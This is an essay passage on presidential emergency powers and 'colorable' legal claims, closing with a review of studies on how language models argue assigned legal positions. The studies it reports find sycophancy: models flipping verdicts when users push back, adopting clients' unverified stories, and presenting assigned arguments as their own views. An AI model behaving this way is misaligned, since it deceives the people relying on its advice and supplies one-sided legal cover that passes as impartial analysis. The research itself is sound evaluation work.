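- If the action is incompatible with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its lowest. He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

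Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

A president's lawyers therefore look for a statute whose words might cover the action, which would move the action from the weakest category to the strongest. Emergency statutes are useful for this because Congress writes them broadly to cover dangers it cannot foresee.

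### Five disputes compared

The table shows the number of days from the president's action to the latest ruling on it. For the National Guard, it lists Los Angeles and Chicago separately because the interim rulings differed.

| Action | Text relied on | Best argument for | Best argument against | Days | Latest ruling | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | Article II as a whole | A strike would cut arms supplies in wartime, and earlier presidents had seized plants | Congress had declined to grant this power | 55 | Unlawful, 6–3 | The government had nominally run the mills for eight weeks |
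| Eviction moratorium, August 3, 2021 | A 1944 law allowing measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading | Evicted people crowd in with others and spread the virus | The law's examples are measures such as fumigation and pest control | 23 | Blocked, 6–3 | Most renters had three more weeks of protection |
| Tariffs, February 1, 2025 | IEEPA's power to "regulate... importation" | A president who can ban imports can surely tax them | IEEPA never mentions tariffs, and taxing belongs to Congress | 384 | Unlawful, 6–3 | Importers had paid about $166 billion |
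| Alien Enemies Act, March 14, 2025 | "Invasion or predatory incursion" by a "foreign nation or government" | Judges should not second-guess a finding of invasion | A criminal gang is not a government, and its crimes are not military attacks | 517 | Appeal dismissed as moot | The government had sent Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador |
| National Guard in Los Angeles, June 7, 2025 | A president "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws | Protesters had attacked federal vehicles and entered a federal building's garage | Officers were still able to enforce the law | 503 | Probably unlawful | The deployment had ended months earlier |
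| National Guard in Chicago, October 4, 2025 | The same | Crowds had obstructed and assaulted federal officers | "Regular forces" means the military, which the president had not shown to be inadequate | 80 | Probably unlawful | Courts had kept the troops off the streets for nearly all of that time |

Claims of emergency power usually failed because judges found that the statute did not authorize the president's action. A judge can reach that conclusion while accepting everything the president says about the danger. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency, and nobody disputed that there was a pandemic.

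### Buying time

President Biden was unusually open about how a colorable legal argument could gain him time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had first restricted evictions under Trump in September 2020. In June 2021 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave the restrictions in place. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority and that only Congress could extend the restrictions past July. Congress did not extend them, and on August 3 the CDC issued a new order limited to counties where COVID-19 was spreading quickly. Biden told reporters that most constitutional scholars thought the order was unlikely to survive in court, though several key ones thought it might. He added that "by the time it gets litigated, it will probably give some additional time" to distribute $45 billion in help with rent.

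The new eviction moratorium lasted 23 days. Biden obeyed the ruling that ended it, and he had used the time to help tenants, not to entrench himself in office. But the ruling could not undo what landlords lost in those weeks, and another president could use the same method for worse purposes.

President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs on most imports from China, Canada and Mexico, then on imports from nearly every trading partner. The tariffs lasted more than a year. Kavanaugh made the best case for them in his dissent from the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Everyone agreed that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows a president to block all imports from China, so he thought it odd to conclude that it forbids a one-dollar tariff on them. President Nixon had also imposed a 10 percent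 tariff in 1971, and a court had upheld it under an older statute with the same words. Congress reused those words in IEEPA in 1977, presumably knowing this.

Chief Justice John Roberts answered that Congress had listed nine things a president may do to imports and exports, and taxing them was not one. When Congress does delegate power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the rate or duration. IEEPA also lets presidents "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax, so "regulate" can hardly include taxation. No earlier president had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years.

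Six justices accepted that reading. In a part of the opinion that only two colleagues joined, Roberts also wrote that a "colorable textual basis" is not enough for a power of such economic importance. He applied the major questions doctrine, which requires a president to have clear authorization from Congress. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. The Court has therefore not adopted a general rule that colorable readings of emergency statutes fail, although several of its recent decisions point that way.

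Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025 and a federal appeals court agreed in August. Neither ruling took effect during the appeals, according to an encyclopedia entry on *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, so the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months after its first defeat. Letting it do so was defensible because a court can order a refund but cannot easily collect a tax that it wrongly suspended. Three justices and four appeals judges also thought the tariffs were lawful.

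Still, the refunds have not undone the tariffs' effects. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that the government had repaid more than $115 billion by August 2026, but thousands of importers were still waiting. Many were small businesses without the lawyers or paperwork to make a claim. The government has argued that only importers who sued should get refunds. On October 8, a judge certified a class action for importers who had not sued, and the government had until December 9 to respond to their request for automatic repayment.

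The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the tariffs, estimated their cost at $1,000 per household in 2025. Customers who paid higher prices get money back only if the companies choose to pass it on. The government said it had used the tariffs to reach trade agreements, which the ruling did not cancel.

Within hours of the ruling, the administration replaced the tariffs with new ones under a different statute, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That statute caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days, while the power Trump lost had no limit on either.

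### When a court asks only for a colorable claim

In the National Guard cases, a colorable claim was enough to win in court for a time. In June 2025, after protests over immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump called up 4,000 members of the California National Guard against the governor's wishes. He relied on a statute that lets a president take over a state's Guard if there is an invasion, a rebellion or an inability to execute the laws "with the regular forces." A trial judge blocked the order within a week, but three Ninth Circuit judges put that ruling on hold in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). They rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's decision, but they asked only whether it reflected "a colorable assessment of the facts and law" and found that it probably did.

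Trump said he would use the ruling to justify sending troops elsewhere, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court backs Trump control of National Guard in LA for now* (2025). In October, the Ninth Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025) applied the same test and lifted a block on using the Guard in Portland. In a statement attached to a later order in *Newsom v. Trump*, Judge Marsha Berzon objected that the court had largely deferred to the President's own view of whether his actions were legal. Her criticism is persuasive on questions of law, because a president has better information than a court only about the facts.

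The test soon changed. When Trump sent the Guard to Chicago in October, lower courts blocked the deployment within days, and on December 23 the Supreme Court refused to lift the block. The government had argued that "regular forces" meant civilian officers. Goldsmith (2025) explains in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* that the Court thought the phrase probably meant the regular military. The President would therefore have to show that even the army could not execute the laws. Deference to his account of the protests no longer helped him much, because he had been trying to prove only that civilian officers could not execute them.

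The government then tried to drop its appeals. In February, Chief Judge Murguia (2026) of the Ninth Circuit granted its request in the Portland case. California objected in the Los Angeles case. In its *Plaintiffs appellees opposition to motion to dismiss* (2026), the State of California asked the court to decide the case or vacate the deferential ruling of June 2025, which future presidents could otherwise cite.

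The Ninth Circuit refused to dismiss the Los Angeles case, according to Moore (2026) in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*. On October 23, 2026, a divided panel found that the deployment had probably been illegal. It held that calling the protests a rebellion was not even "a colorable assessment," as quoted in a release from the state governor's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Ilya Somin, a law professor who had criticized the 2025 ruling, noted that the decision had little immediate effect because the troops had already left. But Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, thought it mattered for later cases because the judges gave the President only limited deference and defined rebellion narrowly.

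President Trump relied on the same statute and similar facts to deploy troops in Los Angeles and Chicago, and eventually lost both cases. In Los Angeles he won the first appeal, and troops stayed for about six months, although WGBH (2025) reported that only around 100 remained by the end. In Chicago he lost the first appeal, and the troops spent most of the dispute waiting at their bases. The interim rulings mattered more to people in both cities than the final one did. Just Security describes two other options that the Supreme Court left open, though the Court's reasoning makes both harder. Trump could claim inherent power to send active-duty troops, or invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows the military to enforce the law in some emergencies.

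### A claim that never got a final answer

On March 14, 2025, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The act lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country. According to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*, presidents had used it only three times before, each time in a declared war. Trump asserted in his proclamation that the gang was working with Venezuela's government and had invaded the United States.

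The government published the proclamation on March 15, when it was already preparing to fly people out. A judge in Washington ordered a halt later that day, but this was too late for the men already in the air, because the government did not turn their planes back. The men went to a prison in El Salvador, and the US government argued that American courts could not order their release. More than 250 deported migrants returned to Venezuela in July under a deal between the governments.

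The courts acted quickly enough for everyone else. On April 7 the Supreme Court lifted the Washington judge's order because it thought the detainees had to sue where they were being held, but it required the government to give them notice and a chance to go to court before removing them. Twelve days later, when the government appeared to be about to remove a group from Texas without proper notice, the Court forbade it in an order issued shortly before 1 a.m. Vladeck reports in *The End of the Alien Enemies* that there is no public sign of anyone being removed under the act since March 15, 2025.

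In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Alien Enemies Act did not apply. Kudrin and Thomas (2025), in *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*, explain that the majority found no invasion or predatory incursion even on the government's version of the facts. Instead of appealing to the Supreme Court, the government asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. Rehearing the case erased the panel's ruling. Meanwhile, the government removed the three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. On August 13, 2026, Chief Judge Elrod and most of her colleagues dismissed the appeal because there was no one left they could help. They saw nothing improper in the removals, which the Supreme Court had expressly allowed.

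Vladeck, a law professor, thinks the government avoided a decision because it expected to lose. Whatever its motive, no binding precedent now prevents this president or a later one from trying the theory again. A government can keep a weak argument available by giving up the cases in which a court might reject it. Other claims never reach a judge, including those in most legal opinions about the use of force abroad.

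### South Korea

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. The constitution allows this in war, armed conflict or a "similar national emergency" that calls for military force. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, had repeatedly moved to impeach Yoon's officials and was cutting his budget, and he justified the declaration by saying that this had paralyzed the state. The army then issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers went to the Assembly building and the election commission.

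The constitution also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Lawmakers climbed fences to get into the building, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on December 14.

South Korea's Constitutional Court voted 8–0 on April 4, 2025, to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol from office. It held that it could review a declaration of martial law even though the decision was highly political. It accepted that Yoon may have felt great frustration with the National Assembly, but found that a political deadlock was not the kind of emergency the constitution required and that he could have dealt with it by ordinary means. It also rejected his claim that he had only wanted to warn the public, since he had sent troops to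 obstruct the Assembly. In February 2026, a trial court in Seoul sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, largely because he had used soldiers to try to paralyze the legislature.

The Constitutional Court took four months to rule, which would have been far too slow if the Assembly had not acted. But the Assembly was also lucky. The court noted that lawmakers could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and many soldiers and police carried out their orders halfheartedly.

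### Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022. The following January, police searching his former justice minister's home found a draft decree that would have declared a "state of defense" at the headquarters of the court that runs elections. The government would then have reviewed the election result. Brazil's constitution allows a president to declare a state of defense in a limited area when "grave and imminent institutional instability" threatens public order. But the president must send the decree to Congress within 24 hours, and nothing in the constitution allows him to use it to overturn an election.

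Bolsonaro's supporters also relied on Article 142, under which the armed forces defend the country and guarantee the "constitutional powers," meaning the branches of government. The jurist Ives Gandra Martins had argued that if two branches came into conflict, one of them could ask the military to settle it. On this theory, the armed forces had a "moderating power" like the one Brazil's emperors held in the nineteenth century. The theory had some basis in the text, but it would have put soldiers above the courts that the same article requires them to protect. In April 2024, the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, unanimously rejected the theory.

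The commanders of the army and air force testified that Bolsonaro had discussed such measures with them in December 2022 and that they refused to take part. Bolsonaro never issued a decree, and he said he had only considered options that the constitution allowed.

In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Federal Court convicted Jair Bolsonaro 4–1 of attempting a coup and related crimes, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The majority treated the drafts and the meetings with commanders as part of carrying out the plan. They reasoned that the law punishes the attempt because nobody would be left to prosecute a successful coup. Justice Luiz Fux dissented, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the evidence against Bolsonaro showed at most preparation, which Brazilian law generally does not punish. His objection is serious, since governments should be able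 to discuss doubtful legal options without fear of prison. But Bolsonaro went beyond seeking legal advice when he took the plan to military commanders.

### When delay decides the outcome

A colorable claim is most useful to a president when it keeps an order in force during litigation and the order's effects are hard to undo. Truman kept the steel mills for 55 days, but the seizure was easy to undo. The owners got the mills back the day he lost in court, and the strike he had feared began almost at once. The tariffs lasted much longer, and refunds could only partly repair their effects. The deportation flights took only a few hours to have effects that were hard to undo.

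Speed alone would not solve the problem, because some contested claims turn out to be lawful. In 1976 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld President Ford's fees on imported oil, although the statute referred only to adjusting imports. In 1981 it upheld orders by Presidents Carter and Reagan that carried out a deal to free American hostages in Iran, including one that suspended lawsuits against Iran in American courts. The Court admitted that no statute specifically authorized the suspension, and relied instead on a long history of presidents settling claims against foreign governments and Congress accepting it. A judge who blocked the deal as soon as someone disputed it might have caused serious harm.

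A legal justification that lawyers find after the fact may still be correct, and the first court to reject it may be wrong. Nixon's tariff illustrates both. According to the Supreme Court's account in the tariff case, Nixon did not originally rely on the statute under which the tariff was later upheld, and his administration's lawyers raised it only after importers had sued. A trial court ruled against the tariff in 1974, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in 1975, long after Nixon had ended the tariff.

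Legislatures can avoid some of this difficulty because they can end an emergency order without deciding whether it is legal. South Korea's Assembly needed only a majority to do so, while the US Congress usually has to override a veto. Kavanaugh pointed out in his tariff dissent that Congress is "not a helpless bystander," because either house can refuse to fund the policy, but that money is usually part of a much larger budget that Congress may not vote on for months.

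## How well do AI systems argue for a conclusion chosen in advance?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can already argue well for a legal conclusion chosen in advance. They are less reliable at judging which side is right, and they often overstate their confidence. A lawyer advising on a contested order has to decide which side is right and how confident to be, but one who only has to supply legal cover can skip both steps and write the most persuasive argument for the answer the client wants.

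### Writing for an assigned side

Early tests mostly measured legal knowledge. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) says that the first version of ChatGPT, released in late 2022 and running on GPT-3.5, passed law school exams but struggled with complex reasoning. The paper adds that its successor, GPT-4, reportedly outscored 90 percent of human test-takers on a US bar exam. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model got top grades on law school exams. In a randomized trial that year, Daniel Schwarcz and others found that AI tools generally helped law students work faster and better.

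A good exam grade doesn't show that a model can argue equally well for either side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advising or Convincing?*, using 220 contested questions about policy, morals, social conventions, software and AI, though not law. They first made each of six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, choose between two opposing answers to each question. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked for the strongest good-faith argument for each answer. Two other AI models scored every response from −4, strongly for one side, to +4, strongly for the other.

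A perfect advocate would score +4 when asked to argue one side and −4 when asked to argue the other. Half the difference between those scores is 4, and their average is 0. For the six models together, half the difference was 3.87 and the average was close to 0, so the answers they had chosen earlier had almost no effect on their arguments.

The models differed much more when Pradhan and colleagues asked them to think through a policy question with a user who already leaned toward one side. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly backed the user's side. Grok 4.6 tended to push its own answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and another model reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. All six could argue either side on request, so these differences probably come from how companies trained them.

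When assigned a side to argue, the model presented the view as its own in 99 percent of responses. An official could therefore request a one-sided argument and circulate it as impartial advice, and a reader who had not seen the request would have little way to tell.

The closest legal test is in Suttle and Lillis (2026), *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side. Other models, and different settings of the same ones, then acted as judges in 20 set-ups. Each AI judge read the facts and one argument per side, written by two different models, and chose a winner.

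The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each would have won about half the time if argument quality made no difference. Instead, the stronger advocates won about 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63 percent and more than 90 percent of the time. The widest gap was between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models write more persuasive legal arguments.

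Human readers only partly confirmed the AI judges' rankings. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. But they agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may have been responding partly to features that lawyers don't value.

Legal content seems to have mattered, because models that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat the same models without it in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Arguments that relied mainly on a law's text also did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose, perhaps because advocates turn to purpose when the text is against them.

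### Judging which side is right

In the same experiment, when the largest commercial models clearly preferred one side of a disputed case, they favored the side that had won only 36 to 55 percent of the time. The real judges had disagreed too, and 15 cases is a small sample, so this doesn't prove that the models were wrong. But it gives an official little reason to rely on a model's verdict to predict how a court would rule on a close question.

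The order of the arguments also affected the verdicts, although it has no legal significance. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the two sides reversed. The largest commercial models changed their verdict in 11 to 18 percent of trials, and one small model did so in 58 percent.

Government lawyers often hear only one side, so Suttle and Lillis's tests with one-sided arguments are especially relevant. They let each model decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument written by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The model saw the argument either in a new conversation or as a user's reply to its first answer. The table shows how often models changed their verdict, with a range covering each model's two reasoning settings.

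| Model | Argument in a new conversation | Argument in reply to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hard to persuade with an argument alone, but changed its answer more often than not when a user pushed back. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to support the user's view or interest at the expense of accuracy. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer more often when a user challenged it, so not all models share this weakness. Still, an official who gets an unwelcome answer can argue back, and with some models this will usually work.

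Models may be better than people at ignoring some irrelevant facts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to professional judges. The judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while GPT-4o ignored that and followed precedent. This is an advantage, provided the precedents are genuine and still in force.

### Misleading authorities

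Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how AI models answer legal questions when the legal texts they are given are wrong. They used an AI model to write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, for example when a new regulation repeals an old one. Seven models answered the questions with no documents, with the correct legal texts, and with altered texts. The altered texts pointed toward a wrong answer without stating it, for example by changing a date, narrowing a law's scope or reversing which rule prevailed. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

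The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from a parallel test on medical exam questions.

| Model | Law, no documents | Law, correct documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
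| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. With altered documents, six of the seven models did worse than that. GPT-OSS 120B answered most of the questions correctly without any help, but got nearly all of them wrong after reading false texts.

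The three most capable models scored lowest on the altered legal texts, which fits Molfetta and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are worse at resisting misleading authority. But the trend is uneven, since the smallest model did worse than the three next in size. Their claim that law is more vulnerable than medicine holds clearly for the two GPT-OSS models and slightly for Gemini, but the other four models did worse on the medical questions.

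The results show that a model's legal analysis is only as reliable as the legal sources it receives, and an official who wants a particular answer may be the one choosing those sources. A human lawyer given a subtly altered regulation, with no way to look up the original, might also get the answer wrong, so the results don't show that lawyers would have done better.

The prestige of a source can also matter. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several older models on questions that came with a suggested wrong answer. When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned step by step, it switched from an originally correct answer to the suggested wrong one in 1.3 percent of cases if the suggestion came from the user, and in 11.6 percent if it came from a "Stanford professor". An official's title could have a similar effect.

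Reasoning step by step usually made the models less sycophantic. When a model still adopted the suggestion on a question without a single correct answer, it tended to write a one-sided justification that ignored the trade-offs. Such justifications make bad advice harder to spot.

### Adopting the client's story

A legal opinion can also go wrong by accepting the client's account of the facts, as the OLC's opinion on the boat strikes reportedly did. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models for a similar weakness, using 264 cases from Chinese law and 197 from US federal courts.

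For each case, legal experts separated what the client believed from what the court found. About two-thirds of the facts were in dispute. An AI model then played the client and was given only the client's version. The model under test played the lawyer, asked up to ten rounds of questions and wrote a memo analyzing the case. A panel of AI judges scored the results from 0 to 1, and human experts who checked a sample agreed with 95.5 percent of the panel's decisions on individual points.

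The table gives the scores of the leading model from each of three companies, out of 26 models tested.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected the relevant facts | 0.837 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Treated those facts correctly in light of the court record | 0.583 | 0.518 | 0.531 |
| Addressed the decisive legal issues | 0.541 | 0.425 | 0.348 |
| Based its claims on the conversation | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.873 |

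All three models collected many more facts than they handled correctly. Zhang and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of sycophancy, because it appears when a memo repeats the client's story without correcting it. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 percent of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But it adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first establishing whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. It scored 0.1 for its treatment of the facts and 0 on the legal issues.

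Another model, Kimi-K2.6, interviewed an evasive client in a case about an online report. It filled gaps in the client's account with assumptions that strengthened the case, for example that the report was fabricated.

The gap measures sycophancy only indirectly, because a model could also mishandle the facts if it doesn't know the relevant law or if the client never mentioned something important. The memos were worse when clients were deferential or reluctant to talk than when they challenged the lawyer, which fits clients leaving things out at least as well as it fits sycophancy. The individual cases are better evidence, since they show a model building legal support for a theory it had not checked.

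Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now. Even a model that scores low on DLawBench could still be useful for legal cover, because the benchmark penalizes memos that accept the client's version of events and support it with professional-sounding law. An official seeking cover would want that kind of memo.

### One question, many wordings

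Some judges have started asking AI models what words in legal texts ordinarily mean. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, did so in a case about whether insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested how much the answers depend on the wording of the question. They took 138 insurance scenarios that other researchers had put to 1,338 Americans, and asked 15 models about each scenario in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, and separately whether the model agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered.

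Models gave the same answer to every wording in only nine of 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario. On the plainest wording, GPT-4 matched the majority of people in about 83 percent of scenarios, after the researchers adjusted for its bias toward one answer. In one scenario, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the house, and the insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people did.

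These results make models look less stable than they are. One of the nine wordings contained a double negative that people also find hard. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the other 14 include the much weaker GPT-2 and small models with little training beyond predicting text.

Newer tests find less instability in models' legal answers, but still find some. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models were each given 500 questions from cases that had divided US judges, with each question repeated 20 times in identical wording. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6 percent of the questions and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. In Suttle and Lillis's more recent experiment, the largest commercial models gave their usual answer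 89 to 97 percent of the time when given no arguments. The two experiments measured stability differently, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved.

Constitutional questions raise a further problem because the person asking often has to choose a theory of interpretation. In *Simulating AI Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), Andrew Coan and Harry Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two recent Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in college admissions. They concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025) that the answers were highly sensitive to the wording of the request and to counterarguments.

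Some of that sensitivity is reasonable, since a model told to follow the Constitution's original meaning should sometimes reach a different answer from one told to follow recent precedent. But a user who chooses the theory may also be choosing the answer. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping," which means rewording a question until the model gives the desired answer. President Obama had a similar choice among his lawyers over Libya.

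### Ambiguity collapse

A person who asks a model only once may never learn that another answer was available. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model choosing one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the people and procedures that would normally decide. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book.

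An emergency statute that permits "necessary measures" could cause the same problem. A careful adviser would explain that lawyers disagree about whether those words could cover postponing an election, give the best argument on each side, and then say which is stronger. If a model answers only that the statute does or doesn't allow postponement, its answer leaves out that disagreement.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that human lawyers also give one answer to disputed questions, and often have to, but they think AI differs in several ways. It is cheap and always available, so one model's habits can affect a huge number of decisions. People may treat its polished answer as final instead of as one opinion to consider. Courts and agencies, by contrast, usually give reasons for their interpretations under their own names, and others can appeal or criticize their decisions.

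Their argument is mainly conceptual, and it is uncertain how much harm ambiguity collapse causes in practice. Models also don't always collapse ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, usually declined to reach a verdict on the policy questions that Pradhan and colleagues asked. Declining avoids false certainty, but an official trying to determine whether an order is lawful also needs to know which argument is stronger.

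### Saying how confident to be

John and colleagues measured how often AI systems are wrong about the law while nearly certain they are right. They gave three systems 60 scenarios based on Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for Perplexity and 31.7 percent for Meta AI.

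The systems did worst on questions about a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force someone to carry out a contract. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment didn't apply to older contracts, but it recalled that decision in 2024, so a good answer would have mentioned the uncertainty. The test may have exaggerated the problem, because John and colleagues told the systems to answer like a Supreme Court justice and reach a definite verdict, which left them little room to express doubt.

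Models are also overconfident in tests outside law. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), models estimated the answers to 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had a gap of almost 40 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence grew as questions became harder, although models were underconfident on some easy ones. A tax lawyer's "more likely than not" opinion depends on a similar estimate, and an error of 12 points could make a position that will probably lose look like one that will probably win.

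A model may be especially bad at assessing its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answers when they came from the model and when they came from a user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when a user had given them, but as high as 60 percent when the model had. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a related problem with an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o graded AI-written answers more generously than human examiners did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the examiners had found, even though it had been given the correct analysis.

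A more direct test would have a model argue both sides of one constitutional question, then estimate each argument's chance of winning in court. Suttle and Lillis had models write both sides of real appeals, and Coan and Surden had models decide constitutional cases, but neither pair asked the models to estimate an argument's chance of winning.

Users can make a model less sycophantic by having it consider what it would answer if they had suggested the opposite. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that this almost eliminated sycophancy in six models, which still responded to real evidence. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. An official who wants to know whether an order is lawful could easily use the first method, but one who only wants legal cover has no reason to.

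## Does AI make legal cover cheaper?

Legal cover requires someone to find an argument, draft it, put a credible name to it, and face the consequences if it later looks indefensible. AI has made finding and drafting arguments much easier, but it has had much less effect on the other two steps.

| Cost | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an argument | Days or weeks of research | Minutes, plus time to check the sources |
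| Drafting it | Days of work by a lawyer, who may refuse | Minutes, and models readily argue an assigned side |
| Getting a credible signature | A person with authority has to agree | The same, though fewer other people have to help |
| Bearing the later penalty | The signer risks dismissal, disbarment or prosecution | The same, with added risks for careless use of AI |

### Finding and drafting an argument

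Greg Jacob spent a month researching the vice president's powers before he rejected Eastman's theory, and Kenneth Chesebro worked through the election rules of six states. An AI system could now draft either analysis in minutes. It could also write each reluctant official a separate memo answering that person's doubts, as Eastman tried to do with Jacob by email.

Presidents gain the least from cheaper legal cover because they already employ thousands of lawyers. It matters more to a governor, a mayor or a group of officials whose own lawyers have refused to help, and to anyone facing a deadline. AI could have helped Jeffrey Clark polish his hurried draft letter to Georgia, but the letter would still have claimed evidence of fraud that the Justice Department did not have.

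Someone still has to check an AI's work. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina described how Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer who had practiced for 30 years, failed to do so while defending a change to the military's health coverage. He testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his brief, panicked and used AI to catch up. The brief cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295, and it attributed quotations and holdings to three appeals court decisions that did not contain them.

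In his reply, the plaintiff pointed out the errors. The judge noted that Renfer's legal contentions were valid, so Renfer had spoiled a sound argument by not reading the cases. Better models, and tools that look up the real decisions, should make such errors rarer and checking easier.

### The arithmetic of opinion shopping

A signature is harder to get than a draft because lawyers can refuse. But an official who is refused can keep asking other lawyers until one agrees. Suppose each lawyer has a chance *q* of agreeing and decides independently of the others. The chance that all *n* lawyers refuse is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The table shows this chance when *q* is 2 percent.

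| Lawyers asked | Chance of at least one yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

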